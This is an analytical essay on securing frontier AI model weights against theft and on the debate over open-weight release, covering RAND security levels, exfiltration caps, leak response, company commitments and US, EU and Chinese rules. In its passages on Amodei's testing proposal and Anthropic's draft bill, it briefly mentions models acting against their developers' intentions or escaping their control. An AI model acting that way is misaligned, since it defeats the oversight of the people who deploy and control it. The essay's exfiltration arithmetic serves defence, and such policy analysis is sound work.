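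The second alternative lets researchers run any code on a server that limits how much data can leave. RAND suggests a limit of 400 KB an hour, which is several times what a person can read in that time, or a quota of 1 GB a month for each of at most 50 accounts. Under the monthly quota, one researcher would need almost 42 years to extract a 500 GB copy of the weights, and all 50 together would need ten months.

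In the third, researchers work without restrictions on a computer with no outside connection, in a room where nobody may bring in or take out a storage device. They leave with only what they can remember or write down. This suits the most experimental work, but it is expensive and hard to extend to many people. RAND suggests giving at most 50 people this kind of access, 100 people output-limited access and 20 people the ability to make copies.

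All three rules make research harder. Popular software for debugging models, or for studying how they work inside, reads the weights directly and meets none of them. A company that adopts the rules has to rebuild those tools or send people to the isolated room.

Encryption leaves a different gap. It protects weights on a disk or in transit, but a computer normally has to decrypt them to run the model, and an intruder who controls the computer can then copy them from memory. Confidential computing closes this gap by doing the work in a sealed part of the chip:

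1. The sealed area generates an encryption key and never reveals it.
2. The developer stores the weights in a form that only this key can unlock.
3. The chip runs only code that the developer has reviewed and signed.
4. That code decrypts the weights inside the sealed area and releases the model's answer, but never the weights or the key.

Confidential computing would protect a model even from the administrators of a hosting company. RAND's experts, who disagreed about much else, overwhelmingly supported it as the next step. When RAND wrote in mid-2024, GPU versions were not ready for everyday use and did not protect against someone with physical access to the chip. Because the developer has to review each new version of the code, the method is probably better suited to a finished model that serves customers than to one that researchers change every day.

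At SL5, RAND would keep every copy of the weights on a network with no outside connection, except the copies that serve customers. A company that sells access to its model over the internet can't isolate those copies, so RAND recommends developing specialised hardware for them.

### Limiting how fast data can leave

Frontier models are large, so a developer can slow their theft by limiting how fast data leaves its systems. At 1 gigabit per second, a thief can copy a 2 TB model in about 4.4 hours. Under a cap of 50 GB a day, the same transfer takes 40 days. But a thief can round the weights to 4 bits first, which cuts the file to a quarter of its size and the transfer to 10 days. RAND advises developers to assume that thieves will do this. It adds that in a mixture-of-experts model, even a quarter of the weights might provide dangerous abilities.

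| What the thief takes | Size | At 1 gigabit per second | At 50 GB a day | At 1 GB a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full copy at 16 bits | 2 TB | 4.4 hours | 40 days | 5.5 years |
| Copy at 4 bits | 500 GB | 1.1 hours | 10 days | 500 days |
| A quarter of the 4-bit copy | 125 GB | 17 minutes | 2.5 days | 125 days |

If nobody notices the transfer, a cap of 50 GB a day only delays the thief, who has the model after ten days instead of an hour. The Discord group used Mythos for at least two weeks, and the SolarWinds attackers went unnoticed for about 14 months. Anthropic introduced preliminary limits of this kind in 2025 and combines them with detection, so that unusual traffic raises an alarm and the security systems block it before the copy is complete. The company also found that setting limits forced it to learn what normally leaves its network, which makes an unusual transfer easier to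 spot.

A much stricter cap on outbound data can help even if nobody is monitoring transfers, because models go out of date. At 1 GB a day, a 4-bit copy would take 500 days to steal. Open-weight models are three to seven months behind the frontier, so the public would probably have a better model long before the thief finished.

The cap also has to cover the whole network. An attacker who controls 10,000 servers needs only 200 MB from each to assemble a 2 TB model, which might not exceed a per-server limit.

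Outbound data is hard to cap mainly because a popular model legitimately sends out a great deal of text. For SL4, RAND suggests limiting all the data that leaves a protected site in a year to about 5% of the size of the weights, with hardware such as low-capacity cables to enforce the limit. For a 2 TB model, that is 100 GB a year, or about 800 tokens a second at roughly 4 bytes a token, which is far too few for a product with millions of users. The developer would have to divide its customers among many separate sites or accept a looser limit. RAND calls 5% an example and says the right figure needs more research. Its experts argued heatedly about such caps, which some considered extremely useful and nearly free and others considered ineffective and very disruptive.

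### What a developer can do after a leak

To respond to a leak, the developer first has to know about it. Logs of who opened the weights help if the intruder cannot edit them. A company can also put a fake copy on a poorly protected server that no employee has reason to visit, and treat any attempt to open it as a break-in. RAND includes such decoys at SL3 but reports that many experts think they don't work. To detect a public leak, staff can watch the main download sites and message boards. They should compare the weights in posted files with the developer's own, because converting a file to another format changes its digital fingerprint.

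The developer next has to work out where the copy came from, using access logs and any identifying marks in it. The leaked copy can't be recovered, but the same person or weakness could lead to a leak of the developer's next model. If passwords or keys were stored near the weights, the developer has to replace them immediately.

Takedown notices are worth sending early. By the time Anlatan wrote to GitHub, other users had already copied the repository. A developer could agree in advance with the largest sites on whom to contact and what proof they will accept, though even a fast takedown stops mostly casual users.

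Warning others may do more good. The best precedent is the NSA's warning to Microsoft about EternalBlue, which let Microsoft release a patch before the tool became public. An AI developer can give a similar warning because it knows from testing what its model does well. If the model is good at finding security flaws in browsers, the developer can warn browser makers and let them use the model to find those flaws before criminals learn to use their copy. If a developer kept quiet about stolen weights, as OpenAI did about the 2023 intrusion, the people at risk would lose time to prepare.

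### What developers have promised

Twelve companies published or updated frameworks in 2025 for managing the risks of their most capable models, according to Bengio and colleagues. Most of the measures in these frameworks are voluntary. Anthropic's framework shows how much a voluntary commitment can depend on its definitions.

In May 2025, Anthropic adopted a set of protections called ASL-3, which includes more than 100 security controls. The controls are meant to stop criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies and "basic insiders", whom Anthropic defines as people without access to the systems that process weights. Anthropic did not promise to stop "sophisticated insiders", meaning employees who have or can request that access, or states that specifically target the company. Yet people with authorised access were the likely source of three of the four known leaks of weights. The approval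 system still makes theft by sophisticated insiders harder.

Hosting partners are another weak point. Anthropic requires them to have equivalent controls, including background protections against insiders and code review by several people. The blog post *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that the company had promised to withstand corporate spies, that this promise covered spies at Google, Microsoft and Amazon, and that Anthropic probably could not keep it where those companies host its weights. Someone replying on Anthropic's behalf said this threat was out of scope and doubted that such firms have teams that steal from partners with executives' approval. The critic was not persuaded, and no outside body was responsible for settling the dispute.

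Anthropic has also changed what it promises. The first version of its framework committed it to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. The third version, from February 2026, separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, commits the company to maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections. It recommends that the industry adopt security close to SL4 for models that could replace the scarce experts needed to design new biological or chemical weapons, and for models that could automate AI research. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following this recommendation alone.

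Anthropic argues that if careful developers stop while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. This is a fair argument against pausing development but a weaker one for delaying better security, because each company that secures its weights removes one target, whatever its competitors do. Better security still takes time and money, and a company that spends more on it than its rivals may fall behind them.

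### What the law requires and who checks

Company frameworks also became a basis for legislation in California, New York and the European Union, according to GovAI. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect both the model and the hardware it runs on. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. Developers that don't sign it must still meet the Act's requirements. The code includes several of the controls that would have prevented past leaks. Signatories keep a register of every device and location that holds unreleased weights, limit who can access the weights, run background checks on those people and bring in outside security reviewers.

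California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies mainly on disclosure. It applies most fully to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish and follow a framework that includes how they secure unreleased weights against theft by insiders or outsiders. The law does not set a minimum level of security, so a company can comply by committing to modest protections and following through on them.

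Under SB 53, developers must report theft of weights as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. If a foreign intelligence service stole a frontier model and no one was hurt, that part of the law would not require the developer to tell California.

| Rules | Duty to protect weights | Duty to report a theft | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Adequate protection, with specific measures in the code | Within five days, under the code | The European Commission's AI Office, with power to fine since August 2026 |
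| California's SB 53 | Publish security practices and follow them | Within 15 days, if someone is killed or injured | The state's attorney general, who can seek up to $1 million per violation |
| White House Accord | None specified | None specified | An auditor the company hires and a committee of its board |

The White House Accord, which six companies signed in September 2026, is voluntary. The companies agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). A committee of independent board members at each company is also to meet by 31 January to review compliance. President Trump described the approach as "self-policing", according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility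 Accord* (2026).

These audits may not cover the theft of weights. The controls described in Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* deal with dangerous abilities and with models that break into other systems, so an auditor could check them all without asking how many employees can copy the model. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the Accord appoints no government auditor and sets no common method of testing.

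A fuller audit would cover the theft of models, which Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) list in *Frontier AI Auditing* among the risks that auditors should examine. They propose four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which they consider the best of current practice, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them. Auditors could rule out serious deception only at the highest level, and the top two levels are not yet feasible. The paper also calls for rules to stop companies from seeking out lenient auditors. The reported terms of the Accord don't mention such rules.

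### What tight security costs

Approvals, quotas and isolated rooms slow down each experiment, and researchers make progress by trying many small ones. RAND's experts disagreed most about the SL4 and SL5 measures that would hurt productivity, collaboration and company culture. Nobody has published a good measurement of the slowdown, so the disagreement is based mostly on experience in other fields.

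How much these controls slow research depends on which ones a company adopts. A register of copies, automatic release checks and access that expires should barely affect it. The more disruptive measures mainly affect people who need flexible access to the largest models, and well-designed interfaces can reduce the disruption. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect security to reduce productivity more when a company tries to protect its research methods, because that means restricting conversations and travel. They suggest that a company could reasonably protect its weights at the fourth level and its methods only at the second, which would still let its researchers talk to each other fairly freely.

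Tight security may also keep out the people who check a company's claims. If only a few dozen employees can examine a model closely, outsiders have to trust them, and a company could use security as an excuse to refuse awkward questions. Brundage and colleagues reply that companies already show sensitive information to financial auditors and possible buyers under strict terms. Auditors of an AI company could similarly work on its premises under a confidentiality agreement, with only some of them allowed to see the most sensitive material.

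That works well for formal audits but less well for independent research. A company chooses a handful of auditors, whereas LLaMA's weights reached thousands of people who could each pursue their own questions. Developers could give more researchers hosted tools that let them study a model's inner workings without reading its weights. Someone would first have to build these tools, because much of the software researchers now use for this work needs the full weight files.

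## What the leak risk means for the case for and against open release

Because guarding weights costs money, slows research and may fail anyway, some people conclude that developers might as well publish them. Others reply that publishing guarantees outsiders will get the weights, which is otherwise only a risk, and that this risk is a reason for better security. Supporters of open release also argue that closed models leave everyone dependent on a few companies that intruders could breach. They add that a release gives defenders the weights too, whereas a secret theft helps only the thief.

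### Would the weights leak anyway?

In July 2024, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued that closing models would not keep them from China. According to Slashdot's *Open Source AI Better for US as China Will Steal Tech Anyway*, he wrote that America's adversaries were "great at espionage" and that most technology companies did little to make theft difficult. RAND's 2024 study also found the industry's security weak.

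Zuckerberg may well be right about China's intelligence services. But a government that steals a model has good reasons to keep it secret, so even if theft is very likely, criminals won't necessarily get the model. They would need a public leak, and how much a leak would help them depends on when it happens.

Suppose open-weight models take seven months to match a new closed model, which is at the long end of the 2026 estimates. A developer that publishes its weights at launch gives the public a model of that ability seven months early. If the developer keeps the weights closed, the public gets early access only if the weights leak. A leak at a random time in those seven months would give the public 3.5 months of early access on average, so the expected early access is 3.5 months multiplied by the chance of a leak in that period.

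The table also includes a developer that publishes three months after launch. The table's figures are based on the assumption that a leak is equally likely at any point in the seven months.

| Developer's decision | 5% chance of a leak | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish at launch | 7 months | 7 months | 7 months |
| Publish three months later | 4.03 months | 4.32 months | 4.58 months |
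| Keep the weights closed | 0.18 months | 1.75 months | 3.15 months |

Publishing the weights at launch gives the public, on average, 40 times as much early access as withholding them with a 5% risk of a leak, and more than twice as much as withholding them with a 90% risk. Withholding them would gain nothing only if they were certain to leak on launch day. A model can also leak before launch, but that can happen whether or not the developer plans to publish, so it does not favour either policy.

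These figures measure early access, not harm. A secret theft adds nothing to them, although a foreign state could do serious damage with its copy, and every month has the same weight, whatever the model can do. Suppose each month of early access carried a 1% chance of a catastrophic attack. Publishing at launch would then carry a risk of about 7%. With the weights kept closed, the risk would be about 0.2% if the chance of a leak were 5%, and about 3% if it were 90%. Few people would accept any of these risks, except perhaps the lowest. If the monthly chance were one in a million, the differences would hardly matter, and the benefits of publishing should probably decide the question.

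The calculation ignores the benefits to researchers and businesses, who would also get the model seven months early. Nobody has measured these benefits well. Özcan and colleagues found few studies of what open-weight models contribute to the economy and had to infer their value from open-source software and open science. A leak would provide much less benefit than a release because reputable companies, unlike criminals, would hesitate to build on a stolen model.

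### Better security instead of release

Withholding weights achieves less when a leak is likely, but a developer can reduce that risk. In the table, cutting it from 90% to 5% removes about three months of expected early access. A developer that has published its weights no longer has this option, while one that has withheld them can still publish later, for example after reassuring tests or once open-weight models have caught up.

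Some supporters of open models also see value in a delay. Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* calls it a "total blessing" that open models reach a new ability 6 to 18 months after closed ones. That lag is longer than most recent estimates, but even a shorter one gives defenders some time to prepare.

Better security is a more convincing answer to public leaks than to secret theft, because no developer can yet reliably keep out the most capable states. Someone worried mainly about China's government could therefore accept the calculation and still agree with Zuckerberg that closing a model gains little against that government.

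Strong security could also make states race harder to build the most powerful AI. A forum post, *increasing model weight security might incentivize racing*, points out that winning such a race is less valuable, and losing it less harmful, if the loser can steal the winner's model. Secure weights would therefore make the outcome matter more to both sides. The post presents harder racing as one plausible effect and does not claim that better security does harm overall.

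Once a model has leaked publicly, there is much less reason to keep withholding it. Publishing it officially, as Stability AI did five days after Stable Diffusion leaked, would give lawful users a licence, instructions and a copy they can trust. But it would also add some risk by making the model easier to find and letting reputable companies host it.

### How much risk a release adds

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed six steps for assessing the marginal risk of a release, meaning what it adds to existing risks:

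1. Describe the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Describe how large the risk is without open models.
3. Describe the defences that already exist.
4. Look for evidence of what open models add, given those risks and defences.
5. Judge how easily new defences could deal with the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

One review of seven earlier studies of how people might misuse open models found that six had not completed all the steps needed to assess the risk. An incomplete study can still be right about a danger, but it does not show that open models make the danger worse.

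Kapoor and colleagues then worked through two examples themselves. They concluded that open models added considerable risk of fake sexual images of real people, because anyone could retrain an image generator on pictures of a particular person and defences were poor. They judged that open models added little risk from automated searches for software flaws, because they knew of no successful misuse and defenders could use the same tools.

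Their judgement about software flaws dates from February 2024, when models were far weaker. They also assumed that defenders would keep having better tools than attackers. That is roughly true while the best models are closed and open ones trail them. A leaked frontier model would undermine the assumption, because attackers would have the defenders' best tool without its filters.

People who argue that weights will leak anyway are making a claim about marginal risk. They count a future leak as if it had already happened, so publishing appears to add nothing. Kapoor and colleagues accept comparisons with hypothetical situations, but they want analysts to state their assumptions. The assumption here would be that a leak is almost certain and will happen almost immediately.

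The main objection to judging releases by marginal risk is that many small additions can make a large one. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) compares this to the story of the frog that does not notice its water slowly coming to the boil. Suppose that each new open-weight model raises the risk of a serious attack by 5% over the level before it. No single release looks alarming, but after twelve the risk is about 80% higher than at the start. A leak can contribute too, because the next developer can point out that its own model adds little risk beyond that of the leaked one.

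The report's remedy is to set a fixed limit on total risk and then compare each release with it. Tse and colleagues, whose framework the open-weight developer Z.ai helped write, similarly want developers to review periodically whether a series of releases has changed what is safe to publish. Neither source gives a numerical limit. Kapoor and colleagues also acknowledge that their method does not weigh risks against benefits and cannot account for dangers nobody has thought of.

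### The industry letter of July 2026

On 24 July 2026, while US officials were considering restrictions on Chinese models, 25 companies signed Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Nvidia and Meta were among the first to sign. By 3 August the letter had more than 270 signatories, including OpenAI, Google and Amazon.

The signatories concede that developers lose control of published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace, but they still oppose a ban. They ask the government to fund shared datasets and tests, help start-ups and researchers get computing power, and avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. They also want protections against demonstrated harms.

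One argument for open release is that closed models are not safe by default, since they can be "breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect". The known incidents support this, because even a small group on Discord used Mythos without permission. But a breach of the weights is dangerous mainly because the developer loses control of who uses the model and how, and a developer that publishes the weights gives up the same control on purpose. The risk of a breach therefore makes closed models less safe than they seem, but it doesn't mean open models are safer.

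The signatories are more persuasive when they warn that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. In June 2026, the US government forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. A company running an open-weight model on its own machines would not have lost access as Anthropic's customers did. But the government could suspend the models only because Anthropic still controlled them, and no order could have withdrawn the weights if they had been public.

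Tse and colleagues warn that when many products build on the same few open models, one flaw can affect all of them. Bengio and colleagues say that attackers may be able to study an open-weight model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones.

The signatories also compare open weights to open-source software, where many people can examine the code and fix mistakes. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, agree that openness has usually helped defend ordinary software but expect it to help less with very capable models. Researchers need a lot of time and computing power to find a model's weaknesses and often have no simple way to fix them.

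Outsiders can sometimes scrutinize a model even if its developer doesn't release the weights. Cryptographers publish their methods so that others can look for mistakes, while users keep their keys secret. An AI company could similarly publish its safety tests and let outside researchers study a model on its servers. But some research needs the full weights, and a company that controls access can turn away its critics.

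### Does a release help defenders more than attackers?

Zuckerberg also argued that closing every model would probably leave the technology with "a small number of big companies plus our geopolitical adversaries", as Fudzilla's *Zuckerberg* (2024) reports. He suggested that if a foreign state steals a closed model, everyone else is worse off for not having it.

Defenders can use a model without having its weights, which weakens this argument. Developers usually sell access to their closed models, so a hospital or bank can use one to look for weaknesses in its own systems. A developer can also give defenders early access, as Anthropic did with Mythos. Filters sometimes block defensive work, as Hugging Face found, but a developer can relax them for trusted security teams. Bengio and colleagues note that Google's AI agent Big Sleep reportedly helped stop attackers from exploiting a software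 flaw in 2025. Google did not need to publish the weights of its best models to do this.

Defenders would be at a disadvantage if a state stole a model that its developer had not yet offered to anyone. Publishing models at launch would not prevent this, since the theft would happen before the launch. The developer could help more by telling the government about the theft and giving defenders access quickly.

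A release also gives the model to far more attackers than a theft does. A state that can steal a frontier model already has skilled hackers. Publishing the weights would also give the model to criminal groups that could not have stolen it. Whether defenders gain more than attackers depends largely on how quickly they patch the flaws the model finds and install the patches.

Attackers may have an even greater advantage in biology. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, worries that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials. He expects a defence to take years even in the best case, as it did with Covid-19 vaccines. Bengio and colleagues cite one study that suggests attackers already have the advantage in biology and that AI may increase it.

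The Astral Codex Ten post *Open Questions On Open Weights* gives two reasons to be less worried. It notes that most bioterrorists are inept, since the median attack by a non-state group kills no one. It also predicts that if open models caused billions of dollars in damage through hacking, governments would ban them long before the internet collapsed. But the median is a poor guide to the worst cases, and past attackers had no capable AI model to advise them. A ban after an attack also would not remove the copies people had already downloaded.

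### Amodei's reply

Anthropic did not sign the letter. On 27 July, Amodei replied on Anthropic's website that the company had never called for a ban on open-weight models. He described open models without dangerous abilities as a public good. He also thought stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would achieve little, because terrorists and criminals are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

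Amodei most fears that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States does, a danger that exists whether or not that government publishes its weights. He therefore supports tighter controls on chips and action against industrial-scale distillation. To deal with misuse, he wants mandatory tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. The tests would check for dangerous abilities in hacking and biology and for signs that the model might act against its developer's intentions. Weaker models, such as those from universities and start-ups, would be exempt.

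He disagreed with the signatories about defence. He thought broad access was at least as likely to favour attackers as defenders, and that each model should be tested to settle the question. He accepted that such tests would have to be global to work, and thought China might agree to some of them because biological weapons threaten it too.

The risk of a leak is another reason to test closed models as well as open ones. If testers examine a closed model only with its filters on, they learn little about what a leaked copy could do. Tse and colleagues recommend judging an open-weight model by the worst a skilled attacker could retrain it to do. Regulators could give closed models the same test and require stronger security for those that do badly.

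### Who would profit

Both sides have money at stake. Nvidia sells chips to almost anyone who wants to run an open model. Forlini (2026) points out in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* that open models could give Nvidia new customers as the largest AI companies design their own chips. Replit, a programming company that signed the letter, builds its products on other companies' models, so it benefits when those models are cheap. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* (2026), none of the first 25 signatories sold access to a closed frontier model, although Meta had released its Muse Spark model only as a hosted service that April.

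Anthropic sells access to closed models, and free Chinese models compete with them. Amodei acknowledged that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition but denied that this was his goal. Mandatory testing could also suit Anthropic, which already tests its models extensively and can afford to do more.

OpenAI seems to have been on both sides. It signed the letter and publishes some open-weight models, but it earns most of its money from closed ones. The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans* summarises a New York Times report that OpenAI and Anthropic had pressed the government to restrict their Chinese rivals on national security grounds. This may not contradict Amodei, since limits on chips and distillation would restrict those rivals without banning their models. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official,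 told the Times that the dispute was mostly about money and market power.

Zuckerberg's position has changed along with Meta's products. Fortune (2025) reported that, a year after his essay, he wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source". In August 2026, Meta released Muse Glimmer, an open-weight model small enough to run on a home computer with one graphics card. According to GDN Online, Zuckerberg said at the time that it was "inherently problematic" to claim that only an extreme concentration of power could make AI safe.

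A company's support for a policy is weaker evidence that the policy is good when the company would earn more under it, though this financial interest doesn't show that the company's arguments are wrong.

### Options between closed and open

Developers have options between publishing everything and sharing nothing. Seger and colleagues concluded that some future models would be too risky to publish, at least at first, and looked for other ways to get the benefits of openness. Developers can release a model in stages to larger and larger groups, give researchers and auditors the access their work requires, and let the public take part in decisions about how companies develop and use AI. Seger and colleagues accept that each option has shortcomings, and expect that some models will become safe to publish later, as society gets better at coping with them.

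In a staged release, the weights can leak ahead of schedule if the first users can download them, as they could with Stable Diffusion and LLaMA. The developer should therefore run the model on its own servers during the early stages.

Z.ai did something similar with GLM-5.3. Tse and colleagues report that security partners first tested the model under controlled conditions, and other users then got access through a programming interface. Z.ai published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations, so it could still have kept the weights private if the tests had gone badly.

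American AI companies want protection from antitrust law, which limits cooperation between competitors, so that they can work together against theft and distillation. Another proposal, in the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models*, is to give them this protection if they regularly publish capable open-weight models that have passed independent risk tests. The companies fear that open releases would make distillation easier, and the institute admits that few models may be safe to publish, good enough to compete with Chinese ones and acceptable to their developers.

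### American rules on releasing weights

In 2024, the US government's telecommunications agency found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights, according to Longterm Wiki's *Open vs Closed Source AI*. Congress has not passed a general law on AI, and most of the recent proposals concern Chinese models.

The Commerce Department considered putting several Chinese AI companies on its Entity List in 2025, according to ChinaTechNews' *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI. Washington Has a Different Plan* (2026). Americans would then have needed a government licence to use their technology. In July 2026, after Moonshot previewed Kimi K3, officials discussed sanctions, a trade blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with Chinese developers of open models. The Decoder reports that they shelved these plans after technology companies objected.

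In August, the White House told companies that its voluntary programme for testing advanced models would not cover Chinese open-weight models, according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. This was a setback for Amodei, who wanted both open and closed models tested. Testing before release matters most for open-weight models, since nobody can withdraw them afterwards.

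*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the US government had not put any Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List over distillation. By November, officials had threatened sanctions over distillation but had not imposed any. They were considering a milder measure that would make American companies state on their websites that they use Chinese models, according to a Reuters report in Hindustan Times, *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*.

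Congress is considering broader rules. By 4 December 2026, members had proposed three serious bills on frontier AI, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act goes furthest on releases and would require developers to get approval before each one. The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft.

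The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three. Republican Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced the original version in July. It would have required audits and incident reports and replaced differing state laws with national standards, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The revised version, from Democratic Representative Lori Trahan, would leave stronger state laws in place. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, but Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, think it is still unclear what the party will do about AI.

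CNA reports that Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill. It would let a judge suspend a model that posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The draft would also override some state laws. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

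### European and Chinese rules

The EU's AI Act partly exempts open models from its requirements. According to Longterm Wiki, the exemption has a limit of 10²⁵ calculations of training and excludes any model that poses a "systemic risk", the Act's term for the dangers of the most capable models. The most powerful open-weight models may therefore not qualify. According to Özcan and colleagues, the EU's voluntary code of practice recommends that developers of both open and closed models take basic safety measures before release. Because developers can do little to monitor an open model after release, the code encourages them to concentrate on safeguards, documentation and warnings to the people who will build on it.

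China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies on 16 October 2026. The draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or research papers, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. It would also simplify licensing for open-source exports, so companies like Moonshot could probably keep publishing their models. A closed Chinese model that leaked would not clearly qualify for the exemption, since its developer never released it. But export controls could do little once people abroad had downloaded the model.

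### Which rules would affect a leaked model

Most of these rules apply when a developer decides to release a model, a step that a leak bypasses. They would affect a leak mainly through the security they require beforehand and their power to stop some companies from hosting copies afterwards.

| Rule or proposal | Status in December 2026 | Effect on open release | Effect on a leaked model |
|---|---|---|---|
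| US restrictions on Chinese models | Discussed, none adopted | Would discourage or block American use of Chinese models | None for a leaked American model |
| MONITOR Act | Bill | Approval needed before release | The approval rule would not apply to a leak |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Proposal | A judge could suspend a dangerous model | Might stop known hosts, but not private users |
| EU AI Act and code | In force; code voluntary | Fewer duties for smaller open models | Security duties beforehand and, under the code, a report of any theft |
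| China's export controls | Draft | Exempts published open-source technology | Unclear, and hard to enforce |

An order against hosting companies could be useful, because many people who wanted to run a leaked frontier model would have to rent the hardware. But states and organised criminals could still run it on their own machines.

Security requirements would do more, because they apply before anyone has a copy. *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, June 2026) proposes requiring developers of advanced models to meet strong standards for protecting their weights and to regularly hire people to try to break in. The security rules already in force in the EU and California do not specify how likely a leak must be before a developer should stop training more dangerous models.
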